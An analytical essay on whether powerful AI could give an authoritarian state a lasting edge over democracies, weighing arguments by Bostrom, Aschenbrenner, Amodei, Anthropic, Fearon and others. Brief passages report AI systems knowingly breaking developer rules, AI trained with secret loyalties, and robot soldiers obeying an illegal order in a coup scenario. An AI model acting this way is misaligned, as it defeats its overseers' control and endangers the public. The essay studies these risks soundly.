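# Could AI Give Authoritarian States a Lasting Advantage over Democracies, or Would It Strengthen Defence?

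## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most cognitive work and can run in a great many copies at once. Writers on international security disagree about what would happen if an authoritarian government owned the most capable systems. Some think such a government could overturn the balance of power and remain dominant permanently. Others expect its rivals to resist successfully, because they would have capable AI of their own and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

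Suppose a one-party state has the strongest AI, and the AI obeys it. Millions of copies design weapons, search foreign networks for weaknesses, plan campaigns and work on the next generation of AI. The democracies have weaker AI, along with armies, allies and, in a few cases, nuclear missiles. Their governments must decide whether they can still defend themselves, and whether they will be able to in five years.

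Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that states could count on nuclear weapons to deter a rival with powerful AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2024 essay, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites for the view that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive. By contrast, the political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), does not expect AI to help a state much in taking large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

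### Five steps

The claim of a lasting authoritarian advantage is a chain of smaller claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. An authoritarian state takes the lead in powerful AI.
2. Its lead grows, or at least persists.
3. It turns the lead into military power.
4. That power overcomes its rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.
5. The rivals cannot reverse the result.

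All five steps have to hold. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain about 33%. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because the steps are linked. A lead that grew from months to decades would make the later steps easier, so anyone who comes to expect a fast-growing lead should also raise their estimates for those steps.

The case that an AI lead would grow rests on compounding, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes as a small initial lead becoming much larger because the leader's AI speeds up its own further development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that this could happen through hardware as well as software, with AI helping to design better chips and make more of them. Much depends on how fast AI improves. *Evaluating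 Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, the first project to get there would leave everyone else behind. Today's methods involve long training runs, which suggest months or years, so several projects could advance at the same time with none of them far ahead.

Turning a lead in AI into military power is a separate problem. An AI may design a very good drone swarm, but somebody still has to build the factories, and an army has to learn to fight with the drones. Fearon argues that this involves thousands of small decisions, made by people with different goals and information. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the same point by saying that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. His remark appears in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI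 paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders.

The counterclaim is that the chain fails in the middle. A sceptic can grant that an authoritarian state might take the lead, and even that a successful conquest would be hard to undo. But the sceptic denies that the lead would stay large, or that it would become usable force before rivals could respond, or that such force would get past a nuclear deterrent. The chain breaks if any one of these denials is right, so the sceptic has less to prove than the believer.

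The arguments for the counterclaim do not all apply to the same countries. The nuclear argument covers states with nuclear weapons, and perhaps allies they would really risk a nuclear war to defend, so the counterclaim could hold for the United States but not for Taiwan. Fearon himself expects AI to help armies against non-nuclear opponents, and he mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

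### A lead, a decisive advantage and a lasting one

A state has a lead if its AI is better than anyone else's. It has a decisive advantage if the lead is large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Its advantage is lasting if rivals cannot end it by copying, catching up, forming alliances or resisting.

Writers often treat the last two as the same thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" into use in 2014, and according to Pimpale he meant the ability to set up a single, permanent world authority. Patell and Guest likewise define it as an advantage that lets the winner get its way indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, and add that rivals might expect even a real advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or find some other strength.

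The terms should be kept apart because each condition can hold without the other. The United States has led the world in military research for decades; in 2016, according to Pruet and colleagues, it spent over seven times as much on defence research as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put together. That lead has never allowed it to dictate to Moscow. Conversely, a state might be able to disarm everyone this year but lose that ability next year, once its rivals had stolen the plans. If it acted before then, it might make its position permanent, so even a brief advantage may be harmful. Pimpale considers an advantage permanent if the winner can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while it continues to develop its own.

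Pimpale also wants the definition to include political will. His example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it but a democracy would not, so it would be decisive only for the terrorists. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage requires the expected harm from retaliation to fall below what the attacker finds unbearable. A dictator who cares little for the population may tolerate more harm than an elected government would, so the same technology could be decisive for the dictator but not for the elected government.

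Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the level of human experts, is the most extreme case. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison of its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison suggests how large an advantage must be to count as "decisive", but unlike some states today, the Aztecs had no nuclear weapons.

### Attack, defence and retaliation

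The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to counter each dollar an attacker spends. Suppose a country sends $1 million worth of drones against its neighbour's power stations. If the neighbour can stop them with $500,000 worth of jammers and guns, defence has the advantage, and the attacker must spend more than twice as much as the neighbour to get through. If stopping them takes $3 million worth of missiles, an attacker with little more than a third of the neighbour's budget will succeed.

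A lead in AI could make the leading state richer and change the exchange rate between attack and defence. Fearon guesses that once several states have powerful AI, defence will gain on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors and aim make the crossing deadlier. He is less sure about a one-sided lead in cyber operations. A state that could find every hole in its rival's systems and shut down the rival's command networks at the same moment might gain a great deal, at least for a while. Much of the technology also serves both attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software flaws help both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them, and it leaves open which way AI will tilt the balance.

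Strategists also use the phrase for a second question, whether a state is better off striking first or waiting, given existing forces. When striking first is the better choice, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted.

Nuclear weapons favour offence in the plain sense, because nobody can reliably shoot down a large missile attack, yet they keep great powers from conquering one another. The reason is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack meant to destroy them. Goldstein and Salib explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that each Cold War superpower could expect destruction in return if it attacked the other. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which nobody invades even though it has a minuscule economy and 7% of the population of the United States. He writes that wars used to resemble wrestling matches,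 in which size and strength counted. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To beat a second strike, an attacker has to break at least one of the conditions that Pimpale lists. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive, and the attacker must mind the damage. Submarines do the most to keep the weapons safe because they are so hard to find, but they are slow to replace. Construction of the first Columbia-class boat, the new American missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing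 ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve boats had gone on its first deployment. The tenfold figure is a supposition, and nobody has measured such a speedup, but it shows why a deterrent that is safe today might not stay safe.

### Compute, and who is in the race

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute in training tends to produce a better model, and more compute afterwards lets the owner run more copies of it. Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House volume, describes a concentrated supply chain in which American companies such as Nvidia work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. He adds that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a count of chips is only a rough guide to who is ahead.

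How compute converts into national power is an open question. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If the benefits increase gradually as resources grow, the laggard, the state that is behind, has time to respond. If they come in jumps, a small lead could be decisive, and the laggard has much more reason to consider a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

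In practice, the two sides are China and the United States with its allies. Pruet and colleagues think that perhaps no one else could compete if reaching the important thresholds takes far more resources than anyone has yet spent. Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI, and at the end of 2026 American firms still lead, so the claim is about what could happen. It is unclear whether China is even trying to gain such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

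Companies build the leading American systems, but Patell and Guest count their work as state power because the government already buys AI from them for military uses and may draw closer to them. Foreign governments may also assume that the companies and the government are closer than they are. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American national strength.

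Patell and Guest write about an American advantage and how Washington could reassure the countries that fear it. Much of their reasoning also applies if an authoritarian state takes the lead. Regime type has little to do with whether a lead compounds or a missile gets through. It matters more for which state takes the lead in the first place and for how well a state uses its AI.

### AI that obeys its owner

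In this debate, "aligned AI" means AI that reliably does what its owner wants, whether or not the owner's aims are good. An AI that helps a dictator find and jail opponents is aligned in this sense.

AI that pursues its own aims is a separate danger. Amodei distinguishes it from the use of obedient AI to seize power, and Rendall and colleagues distinguish losing control of AI from the older dangers of a race, which are war and being overtaken. The distinction makes sense because a state whose AI does not obey it has no dependable advantage over anyone. Assuming obedience makes the claim as strong as it can be, but the assumption is generous, since Rendall and colleagues cite cases from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules that their developers had set. Loss of control still matters because racing increases the risk of it. A government in a hurry has less time and money for safety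 work, and coming first does not remove the risk.

### What the evidence can show

No state has yet used powerful AI to dominate its rivals, so the evidence is indirect. Game theory can work out how two racing states would behave, given assumptions about the value of winning and the danger of haste, but it cannot test those assumptions. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 offers some evidence of what a state does with a weapon no rival has and how soon others catch up, although it is a single case and the country was a democracy.

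Engineering analysis of submarines, mobile missiles and missile defences is the most direct evidence on the nuclear step, and some of the limits it finds are physical ones that would apply to any AI. Growth models and measured gaps between American and Chinese systems provide evidence on whether a lead widens or closes, though past rates may not hold once AI does most of the research. Cyber operations and recent wars test attack against defence between real enemies, but with weaker AI than the claim assumes. Studies of regimes can test whether autocracies adopt AI faster than democracies or get more out of it. War games record whether people playing a government that is falling behind choose to attack. Because the players risk nothing, their choices are better evidence about the pressures on a government than about what a real one would do.

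## The argument that an authoritarian lead in AI could last

Most of the argument comes from four texts: a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, and a 2026 policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic. Bostrom explains how one project could get far ahead of the others, Aschenbrenner explains how its owner could use that lead to develop weapons, and Amodei explains how a ruler with obedient machines could stay in power. The Anthropic paper is mostly about what the US government should do.

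### How one project could leave the rest behind

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for the single world authority that a winner might set up. Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter, that a decisive advantage depends on how far the leading project gets ahead of the next one.

Bostrom imagines an AI that takes a year to go from human level to far beyond it. Progress is slow for the first nine months, while people still do most of the work of improving it. The AI then does most of that work itself and needs only three more months. A project that starts six months before its nearest rival will reach superintelligence when the rival is still three months short of the fast phase, and will be the only one to have it for six months. A six-month gap would not be unusual. For six prized Cold War technologies, Bostrom puts the gap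 between the first superpower and the second at between one month, for sending a person into space, and five years, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

Copying the leader normally helps a project that is behind, but Bostrom doubts that it always would. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing. The leader could also stop its information from leaking or sabotage its rivals. If AIs did the work, foreign spies would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

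This is an argument for step 2, that the lead grows. It also partly supports step 5, because Bostrom expects that the winner could disable its competitors and make its position permanent. He says little about step 1, since he does not ask which country would lead, and a singleton in his sense could be a democracy. For steps 3 and 4, he lists skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons research, and assumes that a superintelligence would be good enough at them to win.

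Bostrom also considers why a winner might hold back. States rarely risk all their territory for a small chance of gaining much more. People who plot to seize power have to fear that some of the plotters will turn on the rest. Conquest also kills many people and is expensive. Bostrom thinks an AI acting for itself might have none of these restraints, but here the AI obeys a government, so the first two would still apply. The third might not, because he imagines a technological lead so large that one country could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He remarks that a first strike would then be much more tempting.

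Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in a reply to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread, and that the rest of the world tends to overtake a small group with a head start. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The objection is much weaker against a large state. A country with a fifth of the world's resources would need only a fourfold rise in productivity to match all the others together, provided theirs did not rise too. Brundage, in a review of Bostrom's book, thinks the book "hardly settles the issue" and cites the economist Robin Hanson, who points out that innovation comes from many places at once. Hanson, a former AI researcher, also told Bostrom's readers that in nine years in the field he never saw one choice of overall design make a huge difference. Progress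 came from getting many details right, which is harder for one project to monopolise.

### Turning the lead into weapons

Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons day and night. He thinks they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, then supersonic jets and nuclear weapons, then stealth aircraft.

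At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI is worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress in weapons. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly equal in numbers to the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

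In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) explains the same battles differently. His count is a little lower, at 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops. He agrees that technology mattered, but notes that the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they fought mainly in 1960s tanks without the heat-detecting sights, heavier guns or better armour of the Army's newest ones. He also notes that at the Army's training ground in the Mojave Desert, an American unit playing an enemy with Soviet-designed tanks almost always beats American units in the newest ones.

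Biddle thinks Iraqi mistakes made the difference. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed their positions without protecting them. American crews saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming, and many tank crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run for the shelters.

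To separate the causes, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army simulated the Battle of 73 Easting on a computer. They varied the American technology, the Iraqi mistakes and the skill of the American advance.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-detecting sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Heat-detecting sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
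| Heat-detecting sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Heat-detecting sights and control of the air | None | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a straggling American formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

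When the Americans had every technological advantage but no Iraqi mistakes to exploit, they lost more than 70% of their vehicles. This undermines Aschenbrenner's use of the war, because a technological lead of 20 or 30 years did not produce the war's result by itself. The remedies for the Iraqi mistakes were also old and cheap. Any army can dig its tanks in and tell its commanders to treat silence from a lookout as a warning.

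Other results in the table support his argument. When the attacker had the full set of technology, a single mistake by the defender was enough to ruin the defence. Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's weapons, the closer to perfect the defender has to be, and that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. Powerful AI might give an attacker skill as well as weapons, by planning attacks and spotting the defender's mistakes, though the defender's own AI could help prevent those mistakes. A technological gap of a century could also be different in kind from one of 30 years, just as trenches could not have saved an army of 1914 from a hydrogen bomb.

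The Gulf War is evidence only about step 3 and the non-nuclear part of step 4. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years after the coalition wrecked his army.

Aschenbrenner argues for the remaining steps more briefly. He thinks China could take the lead by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories, and he expects the lead to compound from there. He lists things that superintelligence might invent to find and destroy nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow this down, but he still finds it clear that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within a few years. He passes over the friction that Fearon and Danzig thought most important, the time factories and armies take to make use of an invention, except to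 say that he expects robots to solve the problem for factories.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military controlled all of these people and no other country had anything similar. He compares such a conflict to a war between humans and mice.

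He describes four uses for them. Millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and directed by a stronger one, could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could break into most computers, read the world's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI companion could spread propaganda by learning about a person over years and gradually changing their opinions. AI could also advise the ruler on diplomacy and war, as a "virtual Bismarck".

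Amodei writes that he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. His scenario depends on a large condition, that no other country has similar AI, which combines steps 1 and 2. He gives reasons to take both steps seriously, arguing that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States and that each generation of AI helps to build the next. But he mostly assumes step 3, including the factories that would produce a billion drones, and on step 4 he raises doubts about nuclear deterrence without arguing that it would fail. He explains much more fully why an AI-run dictatorship would be so hard to remove, which bears on step 5.

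That explanation starts from the fact, noted in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Those people can strike, change sides or refuse to shoot, and Amodei believes this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. AI might do all their jobs. Aschenbrenner expects that robot soldiers and police completely obedient to one leader would end coups and popular uprisings. Forethought adds that AI workers would make strikes ineffective, and that the ruler could eventually discard even the supporters who had helped in the takeover. The plotters Bostrom describes would no longer have to fear one another, because one person could carry out the plot alone.

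The same reasoning applies to conquered countries. An occupying army normally needs garrisons, informers and local officials, and resistance works by wearing them down. Machines would be much harder to wear down. But obedient police would not stop foreign states from catching up or forming an alliance, so a government that nobody at home can overthrow may still fall behind abroad. Amodei allows for a similar outcome, in which several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each hold down their own population and none can defeat the others. These dictatorships would be permanent but would have no advantage over the democracies.

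A regime that relies on AI could also be threatened from within. Forethought warns that the people who train AI systems could give them secret loyalties. It is most concerned about the heads of AI projects, but also mentions government officials and foreign adversaries. A dictator who replaced a million soldiers with robots would no longer have to worry about those soldiers mutinying, but would have to worry about the few people with access to the training process. Even if AI obeys whoever controls it, that person may not be the dictator. A careful dictator would guard against this and might succeed, but AI would not necessarily end the risk of coups.

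### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds in which powerful AI has arrived. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. In 2028, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. The lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who help to extend it.

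In the second, Washington has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Chinese companies and agencies have adopted AI faster than their American counterparts. Chinese hackers have broken into important infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the poorer world. The balance of power is moving in China's favour, even though its models are still slightly worse.

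The paper's summary includes the possibility that China overtakes the United States, but the full scenario does not. Its bad outcome is a close contest in which China makes better use of weaker AI. That is a serious worry but a more modest one than Aschenbrenner's, because no one gains an advantage that rivals cannot resist. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests that one side can win for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest for advantage. This fits awkwardly with its first scenario, in which the American lead reinforces itself. If an American lead could do that, a Chinese one presumably could too.

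*2028* argues for the first two of the five steps: that an authoritarian state could catch up if American policy is lax, and that an advantage in compute would lead to better algorithms and then to a durable lead. It gives little support for its strong claim on the third step, that a government with a new model could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Its evidence is that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but buying such systems does not show that the military could field them in weeks. The paper does not discuss how China would get past an American nuclear deterrent. It repeats the argument about automated enforcers in a paragraph and does not explain why the outcome abroad would be irreversible.

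Scenarios can show that a series of events is coherent, and writing one requires an author to commit to details that others can check, such as a lead of 12 to 24 months. They cannot show how likely the events are. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to come true. Anthropic's paper also describes only tight controls with a large lead and loose controls with a small one, which leaves out two other combinations. China might catch up despite tight controls, with its own chips and better algorithms, or fall behind despite loose ones. To support the policy, the paper has to show that those two combinations are unlikely. It offers evidence on chip production and complaints from Chinese executives about shortages, and the case for controls depends far more on that evidence than on the scenarios.

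### Autocratic does not mean aggressive

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects to Amodei's argument on the grounds that authoritarianism describes how a country is run internally, and that people worried about foreign threats should ask whether a country is aggressive. A government can jail its critics without wanting to rule its neighbours. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI.

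The objection makes it less likely that a state would do what the five steps describe, but it does not show that a state couldn't. Aschenbrenner grants that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that, and he cites Beijing's aims towards Taiwan. Those aims make war over Taiwan a danger, but they are weak evidence that Beijing wants to dominate countries it has never claimed.

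Bostrom's remarks about cost suggest a better reply, which is that a government may be peaceful today because conquest is dangerous and expensive. If AI made conquest cheap and safe, past restraint would be a poor guide to future behaviour. Machine soldiers would also leave no grieving families to turn the public against a war. The same applies to elected governments, although they would still face courts and voters.

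Current Affairs also raises the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Amodei's advice could have this effect. He wants a democratic coalition strong enough to contain autocracies, and intelligence services that can use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have a good reason to speed up China's programme. Someone can accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still worry that his remedy would make China more hostile.

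### The same lead in democratic hands

Steps 2 to 5 would apply equally to the United States. Forethought argues that a very small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, and that if this happened in the leading country, the group might effectively control the rest of the world. In one of its illustrations, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

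Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democracies have laws against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but these laws work partly because such an operation needs many people to cooperate, and AI reduces that number. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He is less definite about autonomous weapons and asks for great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army.

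His ranking depends on access to AI, existing political power and a record of repression, but he puts no numbers on any of them, and different estimates could easily change the order. As an invented example, suppose the United States has an 80% chance of getting far ahead and China a 20% chance. If an American government or faction would abuse the lead 5% of the time and China's government 50% of the time, China is the greater danger, at 10% against 4%. If the American figure is 15% instead, the United States becomes the greater danger, at 12% against 10%. A country with good institutions can therefore pose the larger risk if it is much more likely to have the lead.

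The usual reply is that a comfortable lead gives a democracy time to build safeguards, while a close race pushes everyone to neglect them. Anthropic makes this argument about safety testing, and Forethought agrees that competition could rush armies into using AI without proper controls. But Forethought also finds that a coup is more likely to succeed when one project is far ahead of the others. The lead that gives a democracy time to build safeguards would therefore also increase the reward for getting around them. Forethought's proposals for reducing this risk include having governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

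### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit from much of what *2028* asks for: tighter limits on its Chinese competitors' chips, penalties for those who distil its models, and government help in promoting American AI abroad. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper ill-timed and complained that it asked for measures to slow China down rather than for dialogue. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, compared the company's policy writing to religious dogma and accused the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

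Anthropic's interest does not make the argument wrong. Bostrom set out the argument's central idea years before the company existed. A Chinese state newspaper and the companies that would earn money by selling chips to China also have interests. Amodei also names AI companies as a danger and asks for close scrutiny of them, which suggests that winning favours from Washington is not the only aim, though it may also make the company look more trustworthy.

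Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to be careful with claims that rest mainly on its own word than with claims outsiders can check. Outsiders can count chips and test models, so they can check much of what Anthropic writes about the size of the American lead. They have much less evidence for judging its prediction that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. If fielding takes years, as it has for most weapons, a government that is behind would have time to copy the capability or counter it.

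## The argument that AI on both sides strengthens defence

Amodei's 50 million geniuses all work for one government. If rival governments have geniuses too, the outcome of a war between them depends on whether the technology helps the attacker or the defender more. Several writers expect it to help the defender more, at least in the long run. If they are right, the five-step chain can break at step 4 even for countries without nuclear weapons.

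### Crossing open ground

In the Perry World House volume, James Fearon guesses that AI will help defence on land, even though it would also improve the aim of the attacker's artillery, which keeps the defenders' heads down while the troops advance. He sees no reason why AI should improve this covering fire more than the defenders' fire at the troops, who are out in the open. He adds that defenders might get much more sophisticated mines, which they could control.

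AI would make it easier to break into an enemy's military computers, and Fearon thinks this could discourage attacks if both sides can do it. Suppose a general is preparing to send 200 ships across a strait, and the software that allocates their fuel fails during an exercise. The general cannot tell whether the cause is an ordinary bug or the enemy, who may have planted worse faults for the day of the invasion. Defenders have the same doubts about their own systems, but they do not have to decide whether to start a war. Fearon calls the effect "a mild force for peace" and expects it only if the two sides are roughly equal.

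Some of the attacker's uncertainty would remain however much AI improved. Fearon points out that nobody has test data for a war that has never happened, so forecasts have to rely on models with many assumptions. It would be hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were any better. A commander can also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, and no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. But this is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and surprise is one of the attacker's main advantages.

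Fearon's view of land war also depends on defenders having the sensors and mines in place when the attack comes. Because new weapons take time to build, he thinks the largest military gains may go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. A state's ability to do this probably depends more on its society and government than on its AI.

### When both sides have more of everything

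Fearon's argument is about better weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides have more weapons. This matters for AI because software is cheap to copy and robots may become cheap to build.

Doubling the size of two opposing armies can change the outcome of an invasion, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show with a simple model. In the model, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. Breaking through takes twice the defender's strength at that point, and no more than one unit of force is useful at any point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

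If each side has one unit, 0.8 of the attacker's unit gets through. If each side has two units, the defender has a fifth of a unit at every point on the border. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a unit at each in destroying the defenders, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point. The attacker still cannot put more than one unit at a point, and it loses all of that unit in the fighting, so nothing gets through. Growth on both sides helps the attacker at first, while the border has weak spots, and then helps the defender as the border fills up. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

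They illustrate it with the Second World War. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. In 1944 the Allies deceived the German army into spreading itself along the French coast, then concentrated their own forces in Normandy. The model assumes that such surprise always works. If Fearon is right about sensors, a defender might see the attacker massing and move troops to meet it, which would help defence even when armies are small.

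The search for software flaws follows the same pattern. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender has not found and fixed it. When neither side searches much, the two sides tend to find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more ways in. When both find nearly every flaw, few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about.

In a hypothetical network with 50 flaws, an attacker finds each flaw with probability *a* and a defender finds each with probability *d*, and the two search independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Each flaw lets the attacker in with probability *a*(1 − *d*), so the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^50.

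| Attacker finds each flaw | Defender finds each flaw | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 0.1% of the time | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 5% |

If attacker and defender remain equally skilled as both improve, the chance of a breach rises from 5% to 99% and then falls back to 5%. The defender gets almost all of its benefit at the highest skill levels. Raising both sides' skill from 10% to 90% does not help the defender, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% cuts the chance of a breach from 39% to 5%.

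The more flaws a system has, the larger the share of them defenders must find to keep it safe. With 5,000 flaws instead of 50, the chance of a breach is 99% if attackers and defenders each find 99.9% of them, and both must find about 99.999% before the chance falls to 5%. A whole country has far more software than one network, and programmers keep writing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. This is too optimistic for any system in which a single flaw can do serious damage.

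The example assumes that the two sides search independently, which may be too pessimistic. If they use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this helps the defender. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker never gets in. We can't tell from these calculations how far along the curve today's flaw-finding systems are.

### Missiles, drones and new inventions

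Defence catches up only if a defender who fully covers a point can win there and a defender who spends enough can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship defending itself against missiles can meet the second condition. Suppose it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90% chance of a hit. On average, one missile gets through if ten come, and a hundred get through if a thousand come. Filling the sky with interceptors would not protect the ship, because they would get in one another's way. Growth on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker, which is also partly why nuclear retaliation is so hard to block.

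The effect of drone swarms is harder to judge. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around it, which interceptors cannot do. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. Before that point, larger swarms would help attackers, who could concentrate on the least protected targets. A race to build Amodei's billions of drones might therefore be very dangerous for a period, even if the outcome favoured defenders.

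The scaling argument also covers only increases in the number of weapons, not new kinds of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, give the example of the dreadnought, an early twentieth-century battleship whose invention changed naval war in a way that building more dreadnoughts did not. New weapons bring new tactics, which armies learn partly by trial and error, and experts have a poor record of predicting the result. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had given defence a large advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that AI's greatest effect may come from something nobody has foreseen. Their argument is therefore only a partial answer to Aschenbrenner, who expects a century's worth of new inventions within ten years.

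### A defender who falls behind

In the middle of the curve, the chance of a breach depends heavily on whether the two sides' AIs are equally capable. If the attacker finds 99% of the flaws and the defender finds 90%, the chance of a breach goes back up to 99%. The defender's AI would have been good enough for a smaller target or a weaker enemy, but here it leaves about five flaws open, and the attacker will almost certainly find at least one.

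Amodei accepts that drones can fight drones, that cyberdefence may improve along with cyberattack, and that there may be ways to make people resistant to propaganda. But he thinks these countermeasures will work only for a country whose AI is comparable to the attacker's in quality and quantity. He fears that the leader's advantage could compound until no rival has such AI and none can defend itself.

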